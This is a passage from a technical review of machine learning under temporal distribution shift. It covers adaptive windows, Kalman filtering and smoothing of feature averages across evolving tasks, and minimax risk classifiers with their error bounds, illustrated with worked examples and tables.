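apart from a very small term for testing several windows. The learner therefore does about as well as one who knew in advance which window gives the best bound. Under bounded drift, this gives (vΔ)^(1/3) without knowledge of Δ. If there is no drift at all, the error keeps falling as data accumulate, whereas a window fixed in advance from a cautious Δ would stop improving. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a matching lower bound: for any algorithm, some sequence with the same limits on drift forces an error of this order.

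The adaptive learner's guarantee can be much better than the bounded-drift rate when changes cancel out. In one example, the labels in two tiny intervals switch back and forth, so each step has drift Δ but no earlier distribution is more than Δ from the current one. As the history grows, the adaptive learner's error bound approaches a multiple of Δ, while the bound for a window based on the drift per step stays at Δ^(1/3).

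The constants are a serious practical weakness. For the simplest possible class, a single classifier, with a 10% allowed chance of failure, standard inequalities give 4S(r) = 0.69 for r = 512 and 0.49 for r = 1,024. The two windows share half their examples, so their error rates can differ by at most 0.5. The algorithm therefore cannot stop before r = 1,024, even if the classifier has just gone from always right to always wrong.

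A learner with a smaller allowance reacts sooner, but any allowance makes the window longer than ideal when drift is gradual. In the threshold example, suppose a learner compares the average midpoint of the latest m tasks with that of the m tasks before them. Sampling noise gives the difference a variance of 2s/m, and drift adds about 2md/3. These are equal at m = √(3s/d), which is also the best window length. If the learner ignores differences of up to three standard errors, it typically notices drift only at three times that length, or 52 tasks. The squared error is then 0.019 instead of 0.011, which is still less than a fifth of the error of learning alone.

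The noise allowance also has to be known in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement for a related problem, estimating how often each of k possible outcomes occurs, such as each product's share of an online shop's sales. The worst-case sampling error is about √(k/r), but if ten products out of 1,000 make up nearly all sales, the error is close to √(10/r). Under bounded drift, choosing the window for 1,000 products would then make it 4.6 times too long. The algorithm estimates the noise from the sample itself, so it also works when products come and go.

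Drift is easier to detect when a perfect classifier exists at every step, because if no single classifier fits a window of past data, drift must have occurred within it. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives an adaptive method for this case. Its error bound depends on the actual drift rates, which can vary arbitrarily, but the method does not require them as input.

Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues extend adaptive windows to unlabelled examples, on which several imperfect labelling rules vote. A rule's usefulness can change as the data drift. For example, a rule that looks for tails cannot separate cats from dogs if every animal has one, but it becomes useful when tailless bulldogs grow common. Their method compares how often the rules agree in windows of different lengths. To estimate each rule's accuracy, they assume that the rules err independently given the true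 label and that each is right more than half the time.

### Choosing between models

A learner may already have several trained models and need to know which is best now. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use an adaptive window for this, with a batch of validation examples from each period. For every possible window, they calculate the model's average loss and estimate its sampling error from the variation among the examples. They then compare the average with that of every shorter window, subtract both sampling errors from the difference, and take the largest remaining gap as a sign of drift. The chosen window minimises the sum of this gap and its own sampling error. Because the method checks all shorter windows, it can detect drift that is too slow to show up between windows of successive lengths. *Adaptive Window Selection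 for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) similarly chooses the longest window that doesn't differ significantly from any shorter one.

To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the method to the difference between their losses on the same examples. Suppose storms raise one delay classifier's error from 20% to 30% and another's from 22% to 32%. Each model's error has changed sharply, but the difference is still two percentage points, so older months remain useful for deciding between them. With more than two models, they run a knockout tournament of these pairwise comparisons.

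They tested the tournament on two datasets. In one, the models estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, with only five validation papers a week. In the other, they predicted the prices of apartments sold in Dubai over 192 months. The candidate models were trained on windows of different lengths, and the table gives the average squared error of the model selected with each validation window.

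| Validation window, in periods | Share of papers (error × 1,000) | Apartment prices (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The best fixed window was 64 weeks for papers, which drifted slowly, and four months for prices, which changed more abruptly. The adaptive method came close to the best result on prices but had 40% more error than the best window on papers. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, though nobody could have known that beforehand. The experiments left out the part of the noise allowance that depends on the range of the loss, so the tested method allows for less noise than the version with the guarantee.

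### Wavelets in place of a window

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single cut-off with a series of corrections. The simplest version uses Haar wavelets and starts from the average of the whole sequence. The first correction is the average of the latest half minus the average of the whole, the next is the average of the latest quarter minus that of the latest half, and so on down to the latest observation. Adding all the corrections in full would give back that observation, so the method shrinks each one towards zero by a noise allowance and drops those smaller than the allowance. If a sequence of 64 values had a large jump 16 steps ago, the first two corrections are large enough to keep and the later ones are mostly dropped, so the estimate is close to the average of the latest 16 values.

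This method achieves Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. For classification, the learner applies it to each classifier's record of right and wrong answers, then picks the classifier with the lowest estimated current error. This requires solving one training problem, whereas the window-doubling algorithm must solve several, and their number grows with the logarithm of the sample size. The single problem's objective is more complicated than a count of mistakes, but replacing the count with a smooth loss makes it differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient methods can be used. Other wavelets can represent curved trends with a few large corrections, whereas a window would have to be very short to follow them.

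Baby and colleagues compared the methods on artificial sequences of 500 values. On an oscillating signal with known noise, the window-doubling algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.51 at every noise level. The error of eighth-order wavelets rose from 0.007 at the lowest noise level to 0.13 at the highest. Because the window-doubling algorithm's error hardly changed with the noise, it must have come almost entirely from drift, which suggests that the theoretical constants made the windows far too long.

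The wavelets' advantage was less consistent in other experiments. On a signal that jumped between 0 and 1, with strong noise of unknown size, the wavelets had errors of 0.29 and 0.31, while the two adaptive-window methods had errors of 0.21 and 0.22. On the Dubai prices, Haar wavelets selected better models than the method of Han and colleagues when validation data made up 1% of the sales (0.072 against 0.079), but slightly worse ones at 5% (0.074 against 0.072). These experiments involved tracking a number or predicting a price, so they are only indirect evidence about training classifiers.

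### A sharp cut-off and a single speed

Álvarez and colleagues object that a window weights all its tasks equally and then discards old data abruptly. Suppose storms during one task raise the observed share of delayed flights by 17 percentage points. In a 17-task window, that task raises the estimate by one point until it leaves the window 17 tasks later. The estimate then drops by a point, even though the flights have not changed. Gradually reducing the weight of old tasks avoids this sudden drop.

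A single window length also works badly when components change at different speeds. Suppose two components of the feature average both have s = 0.1, but d is 0.001 for one and 0.00001 for the other. Their best windows are 17 and 173 tasks. A shared window of 17 gives the slow component five times its minimum squared error, and a shared window of 173 does the same to the fast one. A window of 24 tasks minimises their total error and suits the fast component, but the slow one still has almost four times its minimum. An adaptive window has the same problem if it chooses a single length for all components.

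## Combining estimates from earlier and later tasks

A learner can carry a running estimate of the feature average from task to task and correct it with each new sample, so that old samples gradually lose influence instead of keeping full weight or being dropped. The amounts of drift and sampling noise determine how large each correction should be, and each component of the feature average can have its own correction. If samples from later tasks are available, a backward pass through the tasks improves the estimates for earlier ones.

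### The forward recursion

The method follows from two equations. For a single component, they are

τⱼ = τⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ  and  τ̂ⱼ = τⱼ + vⱼ.

As before, wⱼ is the change since the previous task, with mean square d, and vⱼ is the sampling error, with variance s. Engineers usually solve such problems with the Kalman filter, which Kalman introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). Álvarez and colleagues apply it to the feature averages of evolving tasks.

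Let fⱼ be the forward estimate for task j, which uses the samples of tasks 1 to j, and let Pⱼ be its mean squared error. The first task has no predecessor, so f₁ = τ̂₁ and P₁ = s. At each later task j, the learner has the old estimate fⱼ₋₁ and a new sample average, whose mean squared error is s. The error of fⱼ₋₁ as an estimate of the new true average combines its previous error and the latest change. These are uncorrelated, so its mean squared error is Pⱼ₋₁ + d.

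The learner combines the two by moving the old estimate part of the way towards the new sample average:

fⱼ = fⱼ₋₁ + K·(τ̂ⱼ − fⱼ₋₁).

K is the gain, the weight on the new sample. Because the two errors are uncorrelated, the mean squared error of the combination is

K²·s + (1 − K)²·(Pⱼ₋₁ + d).

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the best gain, and substituting it back gives the new error:

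K = (Pⱼ₋₁ + d) / (s + Pⱼ₋₁ + d),  Pⱼ = K·s.

If the sampling variance s is far smaller than Pⱼ₋₁ + d, the gain is close to 1 and the learner uses the new sample average almost unchanged, as in independent per-task learning. If s is far larger, the gain is close to 0 and the learner keeps the previous estimate.

In the threshold example, s = 0.1 and d = 0.001. At the second task the gain is 0.101/0.201, about half, and the squared error falls from 0.1 to 0.050. At the third task the gain is 0.34 and the error is 0.034. By the tenth, the gain and error are 0.127 and 0.0127. They settle at 0.095 and 0.0095, where each new sample removes as much error as each new change adds.

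The same formula applies to tasks of different sizes. If a task with 100 examples came late in this sequence, its sampling variance would be 0.01 and its gain 0.51. A task with no examples has a gain of zero, so the estimate doesn't change and its squared error grows by d. A flight forecaster starts every new month with no examples from it. In the threshold example, the squared error is 0.0105 for a forecast of the next task and 0.0125 for a forecast three tasks ahead.

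A learner using only the forward recursion can discard old examples because it needs only two numbers per component, the estimate and its error. These numbers still contain some information from every earlier task. Once the gain has settled, the latest sample has a weight of 0.095, and each earlier sample has 0.905 times the weight of the one after it. The weight therefore halves about every seven tasks, and the latest 17 tasks account for 82% of the total.

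Exponential weighting avoids the sudden drop in the estimate that occurs when an unusual task leaves a window. With a gain of 0.095, a storm that adds 17 percentage points to one task's share of delayed flights immediately raises the estimate by 1.6 points. The effect then shrinks by about a tenth per task, to 1.0 point after five tasks and 0.3 after 17. In a 17-task window, the same storm adds only one point, but the full point remains until the task leaves the window.

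### A separate gain for each component

The gains can differ between components because d and s can. If two components both have s = 0.1, but d is 0.001 for the first and 0.00001 for the second, their long-run gains are 0.095 and 0.010. Their squared errors are 0.0095 and 0.0010, which total 0.0105. The best single window for both components is 24 tasks long and has a total error of 0.0159.

Treating each component separately also discards information, because components often move together. When delays become more common, for example, most of the averages for delayed flights rise at once. A filter could use this by tracking the covariances between components. Suppose two components always change by the same amount, have independent sampling errors, and each have s = 0.1 and d = 0.001. After a long sequence, the fixed difference between them is known, so the learner can treat them as two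 measurements of one quantity. This halves the sampling variance and reduces the squared error from 0.0095 to 0.0066.

Álvarez and colleagues leave the covariances out of their recursions. For the handwritten digits, with 1,568 components, a full filter would need about 1.2 million variances and covariances for the changes alone. A learner with ten examples per task could not estimate that many accurately.

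### The backward recursion

When all the samples are already available, as with a finished collection of face images, the estimate for one task can also use the tasks after it. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Linear Dynamic Systems*, Rauch, Tung and Striebel (1965) derived a procedure, which engineers call a smoother, that turns a filter's estimates into estimates based on the whole sequence.

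To derive it for a single component, suppose for a moment that the learner knew the true average of the next task, τⱼ₊₁. It would then have two estimates of τⱼ. The forward estimate fⱼ has a squared error of Pⱼ, and τⱼ₊₁ itself differs from τⱼ by one change, with mean square d. The best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error, which gives fⱼ the weight

H = d / (Pⱼ + d)

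and τⱼ₊₁ the weight 1 − H. Samples from still later tasks would add nothing, because they are related to τⱼ only through τⱼ₊₁.

The learner does not know τⱼ₊₁, so it uses the best available estimate instead. Let uⱼ₊₁ be the estimate for task j+1 from the whole sequence, and Uⱼ₊₁ its mean squared error. Then

uⱼ = uⱼ₊₁ + H·(fⱼ − uⱼ₊₁),

Uⱼ = H·Pⱼ + (1 − H)²·Uⱼ₊₁.

The term H·Pⱼ is the error that would remain if τⱼ₊₁ were known. The other term comes from the error in uⱼ₊₁, and the weights make the two errors uncorrelated. For the last task, the forward estimate uses every sample, so uₖ = fₖ and Uₖ = Pₖ. The learner starts from these values and works back to the first task.

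If the forward error Pⱼ is much larger than d, H is close to 0 and the estimate follows the next task, because that task's true average is then a much better guide than the forward estimate. If Pⱼ is much smaller than d, H is close to 1 and the forward estimate stays almost unchanged.

Álvarez and colleagues swap these two cases in the text of their 2025 paper, although their formula for H is correct. *Minimax Forward and Backward Learning of Evolving Tasks with Performance Guarantees*, their earlier conference paper (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2023), states them correctly. Two error formulas in the 2025 appendix also have a plus sign where there should be a minus, and one of them would make the error grow with every new sample. The recursions in the main text don't have these sign mistakes.

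In the threshold example, H settles at 0.001/0.0105, or 0.095, the same as the forward gain. For a task with many others on both sides, the squared error settles at Uⱼ = Pⱼ/(2 − H), which is 0.0050. The backward pass almost halves the forward squared error, Pⱼ = 0.0095.

The smoother can also be understood as two filters, one running forward from the first task to task j and the other running backward from the last task to task j+1. The learner weights their estimates in inverse proportion to their squared errors, after adding d to the backward error for the step between tasks j and j+1. The 2023 paper uses this form, and its appendix gives the equivalent recursion of Rauch and colleagues. According to the textbook *Optimal State Estimation*, the two-filter approach is easier to understand but takes more computation.

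### How far back to revise

In continual learning, the learner could repeat the whole backward pass whenever a new sample arrives. To save time, Álvarez and colleagues revise the estimates for only the three tasks before the newest one. They argue that three backward steps are enough to get the benefits of the backward pass in most situations.

Whether three later tasks are enough depends on the drift. In the threshold example, they reduce the squared error from 0.0095 to 0.0075, which is less than half of the possible reduction. Ten later tasks reduce it to 0.0056. If d were 0.1 instead of 0.001, three later tasks would provide nearly all of the possible reduction, but that reduction would be proportionally smaller. The squared error would be 0.062 after the forward pass and 0.045 after the backward pass.

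If a portrait archive gains one decade at a time and portraits change slowly, there is therefore a reason to revise the averages for decades further back. Each revision takes only a few arithmetic operations per component, but training a new classifier from each revised average takes far more computation.

Tasks near the ends of a sequence benefit less than those in the middle, because the last task has no later samples and the first has no earlier ones. In a long sequence of the threshold example, the first and last tasks have a squared error of 0.0095, while tasks in the middle have 0.0050. For faces sorted by age, the smoother would help the 50-year-olds more than the newborns or the very old if all the samples were the same size and the drift was constant.

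### What "best linear estimate" means

Álvarez and colleagues prove that the two recursions give the unbiased linear estimates with the smallest mean squared error. The forward recursion does so given the samples up to the current task, and the backward recursion given the whole sequence. The proof assumes evolving tasks and exact values for d and the sampling variances. A linear estimate is a weighted sum of the sample averages, with weights that do not depend on the observed values. It is unbiased if its error is zero on average, which here means the weights add up to 1.

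The theorem is about each component's own series. A learner can sometimes do better by also using the averages of other components, as with the pair of components that move together.

After a long sequence, no nonlinear method can improve on the filter if the changes and sampling errors are normally distributed, but one can if they have other distributions. If the midpoint moves only by rare one-unit jumps, about one in a thousand tasks, the filter still has an average squared error of 0.0095, but after a jump it takes about 23 tasks to get within a tenth of a unit of the new midpoint. If the learner were given the time of each jump, it could average only the samples since the latest one, and its squared error would be about 0.0007. In practice the jump times are unknown, but a method that looks for jumps, such as an adaptive window, can achieve part of this reduction.

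The filter also does badly with a steady trend. If the midpoint rises by 0.032 at every task, a filter with a gain of 0.095 lags 0.30 units behind. Its squared error is 0.095, hardly better than the 0.1 from learning each task alone and worse than the 0.070 from a 17-task window. Unlike the window, the filter always gives some weight to the oldest tasks, whose midpoints are furthest from the current one.

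Backward learning removes the lag for tasks in the middle of the sequence. Estimates from earlier tasks are too low and those from later tasks are too high by the same amount, so their errors cancel and the squared error falls to 0.0025. Trends therefore do much less harm when the learner has a finished collection of faces than when it has to forecast flights. In forecasting, a filter that also estimates the velocity can reduce the lag.

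### Effective sample size

The squared errors are easier to interpret as numbers of examples. The effective sample size is the number of examples that independent per-task learning would need in order to match the estimate. An average of N independent examples has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the feature. The effective sample size of a forward estimate is therefore

N = σ²/P = n·(s/P).

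Álvarez and colleagues define it through their error bound for a classifier, but the ratio of variances determines the result.

With σ² = 1, the forward recursion becomes a rule for counting examples:

Nⱼ = n + Nⱼ₋₁ / (1 + d·Nⱼ₋₁).

A task's effective sample size is its own n examples plus a discounted number from earlier tasks. In the threshold example, it eventually settles at 105. Drift reduces it to 95 before the next task, whose ten examples bring it back to 105. A forecast for a task with no sample therefore has an effective sample size of 95.

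To find the long-run value in general, let F be the factor N/n and set Nⱼ equal to Nⱼ₋₁. The rule becomes

F = 1 + F/(1 + nd·F), which simplifies to F² − F = 1/(nd).

The positive solution is

F = (1 + √(1 + 4/(nd))) / 2.

With many later tasks as well, the factor is 2F − 1 = √(1 + 4/(nd)), because the samples on each side contribute equally and the task's own sample counts only once. Both factors depend only on nd, the ratio of the expected squared change d to the sampling variance 1/n.

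The next table gives the factors for several values of nd. The last column shows how many tasks forward learning needs to reach 90% of its long-run factor.

| nd | Forward factor | Factor with many later tasks as well | Tasks to reach 90% of forward factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100.5 | 200.0 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 20.0 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1 |

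In the threshold example, nd = 0.01. With ten examples per task, forward learning gives an effective sample size of 105, and adding backward learning raises it to about 200. The classifier's excess error falls from 1.2 percentage points without either to 0.12 with forward learning and 0.06 with both. The backward pass nearly doubles the effective sample size but has little effect on the error rate, because little excess error remains after the forward pass.

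Álvarez and colleagues distinguish three regimes based on the value of nd. When nd is below 1/j², where j is the number of tasks so far, drift has had little effect so far, and the effective sample size grows almost in proportion to j. When nd is between 1/j² and 1, the forward factor levels off near 1/√(nd) + ½. When nd is above 1, the factor is at most about 1 + 1/(nd), so neighbouring tasks add little.

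In the middle regime, the effective sample size is roughly √(n/d), so doubling it takes about four times as many examples in every task. In the threshold example, it rises from 105 to 221 when n increases from 10 to 40. For a fixed speed of drift, sharing information across tasks therefore increases the effective sample size by a larger factor when each task has few examples.

The paper's simple guarantees for these regimes are far below the exact values. For nd = 0.01 and a long sequence, the guaranteed factor is 3 for forward learning and 5 with backward learning, while the exact factors are 10.5 and 20. For nd = 0.0001 at the 50th task, the guaranteed factor for forward learning is 17 and the exact factor is 46. The simple formulas are still useful for showing how the benefit changes with n, d and j.

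Another reason for caution is that the guarantees use the largest d and the largest variance among all components, so a single component that drifts quickly limits the guaranteed effective sample size for the whole task. The filter still gives slow components a low gain, so most of the averages may be more accurate than the guarantee implies.

### Comparison with sliding windows

Álvarez and colleagues compare the filter at the 50th task with fixed windows of 5, 25 and 45 tasks. Their formula for these windows leaves out the current task's sample, while the filter includes it. The table below repeats the comparison with that sample included in every window, and adds the best window that could be chosen if d were known. Each entry is the effective sample size divided by n.

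| Method | nd = 0.0001 | nd = 0.01 | nd = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 5 tasks | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| Window of 25 tasks | 24.5 | 8.4 | 0.13 |
| Window of 45 tasks | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| Best window with d known | 46.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Filter with d known | 46.3 | 10.5 | 1.6 |

A factor below 1 means the window is worse than learning the task alone. Leaving out the current sample makes little difference when drift is slow, but at nd = 1 it would lower the factor for the five-task window from 0.71 to 0.42.

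Most of the filter's advantage over the fixed windows comes from using the value of d. When d is much smaller than s and the sequence is long, the filter's squared error is close to √(sd), and the best window's is close to 2√(sd/3), only 15% higher. The best two-sided window is similarly close to the smoother. In the threshold example, it covers 35 tasks, 17 on each side of the current task, and has an effective sample size of 173, compared with 200 for the smoother.

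For a single component with a known, constant d, a well-chosen window is therefore almost as good as the filter. The filter's advantage is greater when tasks differ in size or components drift at different speeds, because its gains adjust automatically.

### The cost of a wrong d

The filter is fairly tolerant of moderate errors in d. With a fixed gain K, its long-run squared error is

P = ( (1 − K)²·d + K²·s ) / ( K·(2 − K) ),

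where d is the true value and K comes from whatever value the learner assumes. In the next table the true d is always 0.001 and s is 0.1. The third column gives the squared error that the learner would calculate for itself from the assumed value.

| Assumed d | Gain | Error the learner calculates | Actual squared error | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.0031 | 0.017 | 5.9 |
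| 0.001 (correct) | 0.095 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.062 | 0.045 | 2.2 |
| 0.201 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.058 | 1.7 |

Overestimating or underestimating d by a factor of two raises the actual squared error by only 6%, but a factor of ten raises it by more than three quarters. Errors in either direction have similar effects on accuracy, but they have different effects on the squared error that the learner calculates for its own estimate. A learner that overestimates d also overestimates its squared error, which is safe. If it underestimates d a hundredfold, it calculates a squared error that is a fiftieth of the true value, so any error bound based on that figure would be far too optimistic.

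The last row uses the expected value of the published estimate of d, which is too high because it includes the sampling noise of both tasks. This makes the gain 0.73, while the best value is 0.095. As a result, the squared error is about six times the minimum, and the effective sample size is 17 instead of 105. Adding the backward pass raises the effective sample size to only 26, instead of 200.

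These figures follow from the formula above if the estimate of d stays fixed at its mean; Álvarez and colleagues do not report them. In practice, an estimate from three sample averages varies a great deal from task to task. It also tends to be high when the latest sample average is far from the true value, so the gain is often highest when the new sample should get the least weight. The actual loss could therefore differ from the calculated one.

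Slower drift does not solve the problem, because the expected value of the uncorrected estimate never falls below 2s. Even if the tasks did not change at all, a filter using this value would have a gain of √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and an effective sample size of √3 times n. It would always give most of the weight to the latest sample, although averaging all the samples would be best.

Using three tasks of 20 Yearbook portraits each, Álvarez and colleagues found that the classifier for the last task was about as accurate as one trained independently on 30 portraits, a factor of 1.5. When they used three tasks of 40 portraits each to learn all three classifiers, independent learning needed 70 portraits per task for similar accuracy, a factor of 1.75. As a rough comparison, both factors could reach 3 without drift and with a correct d, but they could be no higher than about 1.7 and 1.9 with d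 fixed at its biased mean.

The measured values are just below these lower limits, as expected if the experiments used the biased estimate. But real changes in portraits from decade to decade would also reduce the factors, and equal classification error is only an indirect measure of equal squared error in the averages. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations. Repeating it with a corrected d could show how much the bias reduces accuracy.

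The threshold example suggests that the correction is worthwhile when the sequence is long. A maximum likelihood estimate of d from 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 0.0003. If the estimate is off by that amount, the filter's squared error is only one or two per cent above the minimum.

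## Turning shared estimates into a classifier with an error bound

A window gives the learner a set of examples, which any training method can use, but a filter or smoother gives only an estimate of each feature average and the squared error of that estimate. These numbers don't determine a classifier, because many distributions share the same feature averages, and a classifier that suits one can be poor for another. Álvarez and colleagues therefore consider every distribution that roughly fits the estimates and choose the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over them.

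### The smallest worst-case error

*Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) introduced rules of this kind for a single task and named them minimax risk classifiers, where "risk" means error probability. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) extended the theory to infinitely many possible inputs and to cases where the true distribution doesn't fit the estimates.

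For each component i, let τ̂ᵢ be the estimated feature average and λᵢ a margin that allows for its error. The set of distributions that fit is

U = { p : | E_p[ Φᵢ(x, y) ] − τ̂ᵢ | ≤ λᵢ for every component i }.

The learner then solves

R(U) = min over rules h of [ max over p in U of the error probability of h under p ].

The rule h may be random, returning label y for input x with probability h(y|x). Álvarez and colleagues set each margin to 0.7 times the estimate's standard error, the square root of the squared error from the filter or smoother.

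The small flight example has a constant and an evening indicator for each of 300 flights. Their averages were 0.60 and 0.20 for punctual flights and 0.40 and 0.24 for delayed ones. If these averages were exact, 20% of flights would be punctual evening flights, 24% delayed evening flights, 40% punctual flights at other times and 16% delayed flights at other times. The best rule would predict a delay in the evening and no delay otherwise, and it would be wrong for 20% + 16% = 36% of flights.

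The margins are 0.020 for the two constants and about 0.017 for the two evening components. In the worst distribution these margins allow, delays are more common overall but less concentrated in the evening, and the evening rule is wrong 41.3% of the time. Every other rule has a higher worst-case error. For example, always predicting "punctual" could be wrong 42.0% of the time. Mazuelas and colleagues also show how to compute the lowest error the set allows for a rule, which is 30.7% for the evening rule.

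### Solving for the weights

A computer cannot compare every rule with every distribution. Instead, it solves an equivalent convex problem, called the dual, which has one weight μᵢ for each component:

R(U) = min over μ of [ 1 − Σ τ̂ᵢμᵢ + g(μ) + Σ λᵢ|μᵢ| ].

The weights give each label a score for each input, Φ(x, y)·μ. The function g depends on the highest scores:

g(μ) = max over inputs x and non-empty sets C of labels of ( sum of the scores of the labels in C − 1 ) / |C|.

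Subtracting g from the scores ensures that, for any input, the positive results add up to at most 1. The classifier scales these results up to sum to 1 and uses them as label probabilities. If none are positive, it picks a label at random. A deterministic version returns the label with the highest score.

In the flight example, the best weights are 1 and −1 for the punctual components and 0 and 1 for the delayed ones. "Delayed" then scores 1 in the evening and 0 at other times, "punctual" does the reverse, and g is 0. The dual gives

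1 − (0.60 − 0.20 + 0.24) + 0 + 0.053 = 0.413,

which agrees with the direct calculation. Setting both evening weights to zero gives the rule that always predicts "punctual", with a value of 1 − 0.60 + 0.020 = 0.420. Using the departure time lowers the estimated error by 4 percentage points but adds 3.3 points for the margins of the evening components. With only 75 flights the margins would be twice as wide and would add 6.7 points, so the classifier would ignore the departure time. It starts to use it at about 210 flights. If neighbouring tasks raise the effective sample size from 75 to 300, the same four averages therefore produce a different classifier.

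The last term of the dual is a form of L1 regularisation, a common penalty on the absolute size of weights. Practitioners usually choose one strength for the whole penalty by testing values on held-out data. Here each component has its own penalty, based on how accurately the learner has estimated its average. A component that drifts quickly has a wide margin of error and may get no weight.

Álvarez and colleagues solve the dual by adjusting the weights in repeated small steps. They start from the solution for the closest task, which reduces the number of steps needed because neighbouring tasks usually have similar weights.

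The number of label sets in g may be an obstacle, since there are 3 non-empty sets for two labels, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. Álvarez and colleagues report that computing time grows as 2 to the number of classes, but their datasets have at most four classes. On DomainNet, which has four, the method took 9.5 seconds per task with 100 examples and three backward steps, while every competing method took less than one second. On Yearbook, which has two, it took 0.5 seconds, about as long as the fastest competing method. The exponential growth is avoidable because the best set of any given size consists of the labels with the highest scores, so sorting the scores leaves only one candidate set per size.

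The function g also covers every possible input, which is impractical for images, so Mazuelas and colleagues allow a shorter list of inputs, such as the training inputs. A new input can then have higher scores than any on the list, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

### When the worst-case error is a true bound

The classifier's construction ensures that h(y|x) is at least Φ(x, y)·μ − g(μ) for every input and label. Averaging this over the true distribution, whose feature averages are τᵢ, gives

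R(h) ≤ 1 − Σ τᵢμᵢ + g(μ).

Comparing the right-hand side with the dual gives

R(h) ≤ R(U) + Σ (τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)μᵢ − Σ λᵢ|μᵢ|

and therefore

R(h) ≤ R(U) + Σ ( |τᵢ − τ̂ᵢ| − λᵢ )·|μᵢ|.

The last line is the published bound, and its final sum is a correction to the worst-case error. If every true average lies within its margin, the correction is zero or negative and R(U) is a strict upper bound. If some averages lie outside, the true error can exceed R(U). Suppose the true share of punctual evening flights is 0.25 instead of 0.20. This average lies 0.034 outside its margin, so it can add as much as 3.4 percentage points to the correction, less any unused margin on the other components. The derivation doesn't require the best possible weights, so the bound still holds if the optimization stops early, with R(U) replaced by the value reached.

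Margins of 0.7 standard errors are too narrow for a strict guarantee. A normally distributed estimate falls within 0.7 standard errors of the true value only 52% of the time. If the four flight components were independent, all four estimates would fall within that margin 7% of the time. For the 1,568 components of the handwritten digits, this would almost never happen. Álvarez and colleagues used a full standard error in their 2023 conference paper, which is still far too narrow for so many components.

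Wider margins make the guarantee strict but less useful. Covering all four flight averages with 95% probability requires margins of up to 2.5 standard errors if the estimates are normally distributed. The worst-case error for 300 flights then rises to 47.1%, and the classifier does not use the departure time until it has about 2,700 flights. Mazuelas and colleagues also give margins that are valid for any distribution of bounded features. With 300 flights, these margins are 0.18 for every component, which raises the worst-case error to 50% and makes the classifier guess at random.

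With narrow margins, R(U) can still exceed the true error when many averages lie outside the set, because positive and negative errors in different components partly cancel. If the weights in the middle formula above were fixed in advance, the weighted sum of the errors τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ would be zero on average, and the margins would be larger than needed. But the learner chooses the weights using the same estimates, so it tends to favour components whose errors make the classifier look better than it is.

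Álvarez and colleagues tested the bounds on artificial data in which the boundary between two classes turned by five degrees per task. With ten examples per task, they found that R(U) was a tight upper bound on the true error, averaged over 10,000 repetitions. This result is encouraging, but the test was not independent because they had picked the value 0.7 by inspecting artificial data. The averages also don't show how often the bound fails in a single repetition. They did not test the bounds on real data. The true error is unknown there, but errors on held-out examples, averaged over many tasks, would have given a useful check.

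### Random rules and weak features

The guarantee applies to the random rule. The deterministic rule can have up to twice the error, because whenever it returns a wrong label, the random rule has at least a 50% chance of being wrong too. If the random rule's worst-case error is 20%, the deterministic rule's error is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 40%, though solving a separate convex problem can sometimes give a better bound.

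The threshold example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the midpoint is at 0, all inputs lie within four units of it, and the learner knows the class frequencies and class means exactly. (A normal distribution produces inputs further away only very rarely.) The minimax rule assigns input x to the upper class with probability ½ + x/8. Its error depends only on the class means, so the error is 37.5% for every distribution in the set.

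The deterministic version uses a threshold at 0 and is wrong only 15.9% of the time when the classes are normal, but its error is only guaranteed to be at most 75%. In the worst distribution, three quarters of each class lie just on the wrong side of 0, and the rest lie four units from 0 on the correct side, which keeps the class means at 1 and −1.

Better features can close this gap. If the learner also knows how often each class falls above 0, the guaranteed error drops to 15.9%. But the midpoint moves from task to task, so the learner would need indicators at several thresholds and need to estimate all their averages. The choice of features therefore limits the bound even when the estimates are perfect.

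### How the bound improves with effective sample size

Let R∞ be the worst-case error when the feature averages are known exactly, and μ∞ the corresponding weights. Álvarez and colleagues prove that, for evolving tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(U) ≤ R∞ + M·( κ·√(2 ln(2m/δ)) + 0.7 )·‖μ∞‖₁ / √N.

N is the effective sample size, m the number of components, M the largest absolute value of any feature, and ‖μ∞‖₁ the sum of the absolute weights. The constant κ allows for underestimates of the variances and of d, and is at least 1 when those values are correct.

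The excess over R∞ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the threshold example, forward learning raises N from 10 to 105, which divides the excess by 3.2. Adding backward learning raises N to 200, which divides the original excess by 4.5.

The theorem describes this rate well, but its values are too large to be useful for small samples. In the flight example, with κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the excess term is 11.7/√N. That is 67 percentage points with 300 flights, and the bound on R(U) falls below 50% only after about 6,900 flights. Solving the dual directly gives 41.3% for 300 flights, so the dual's value is the better one to use for a particular task.

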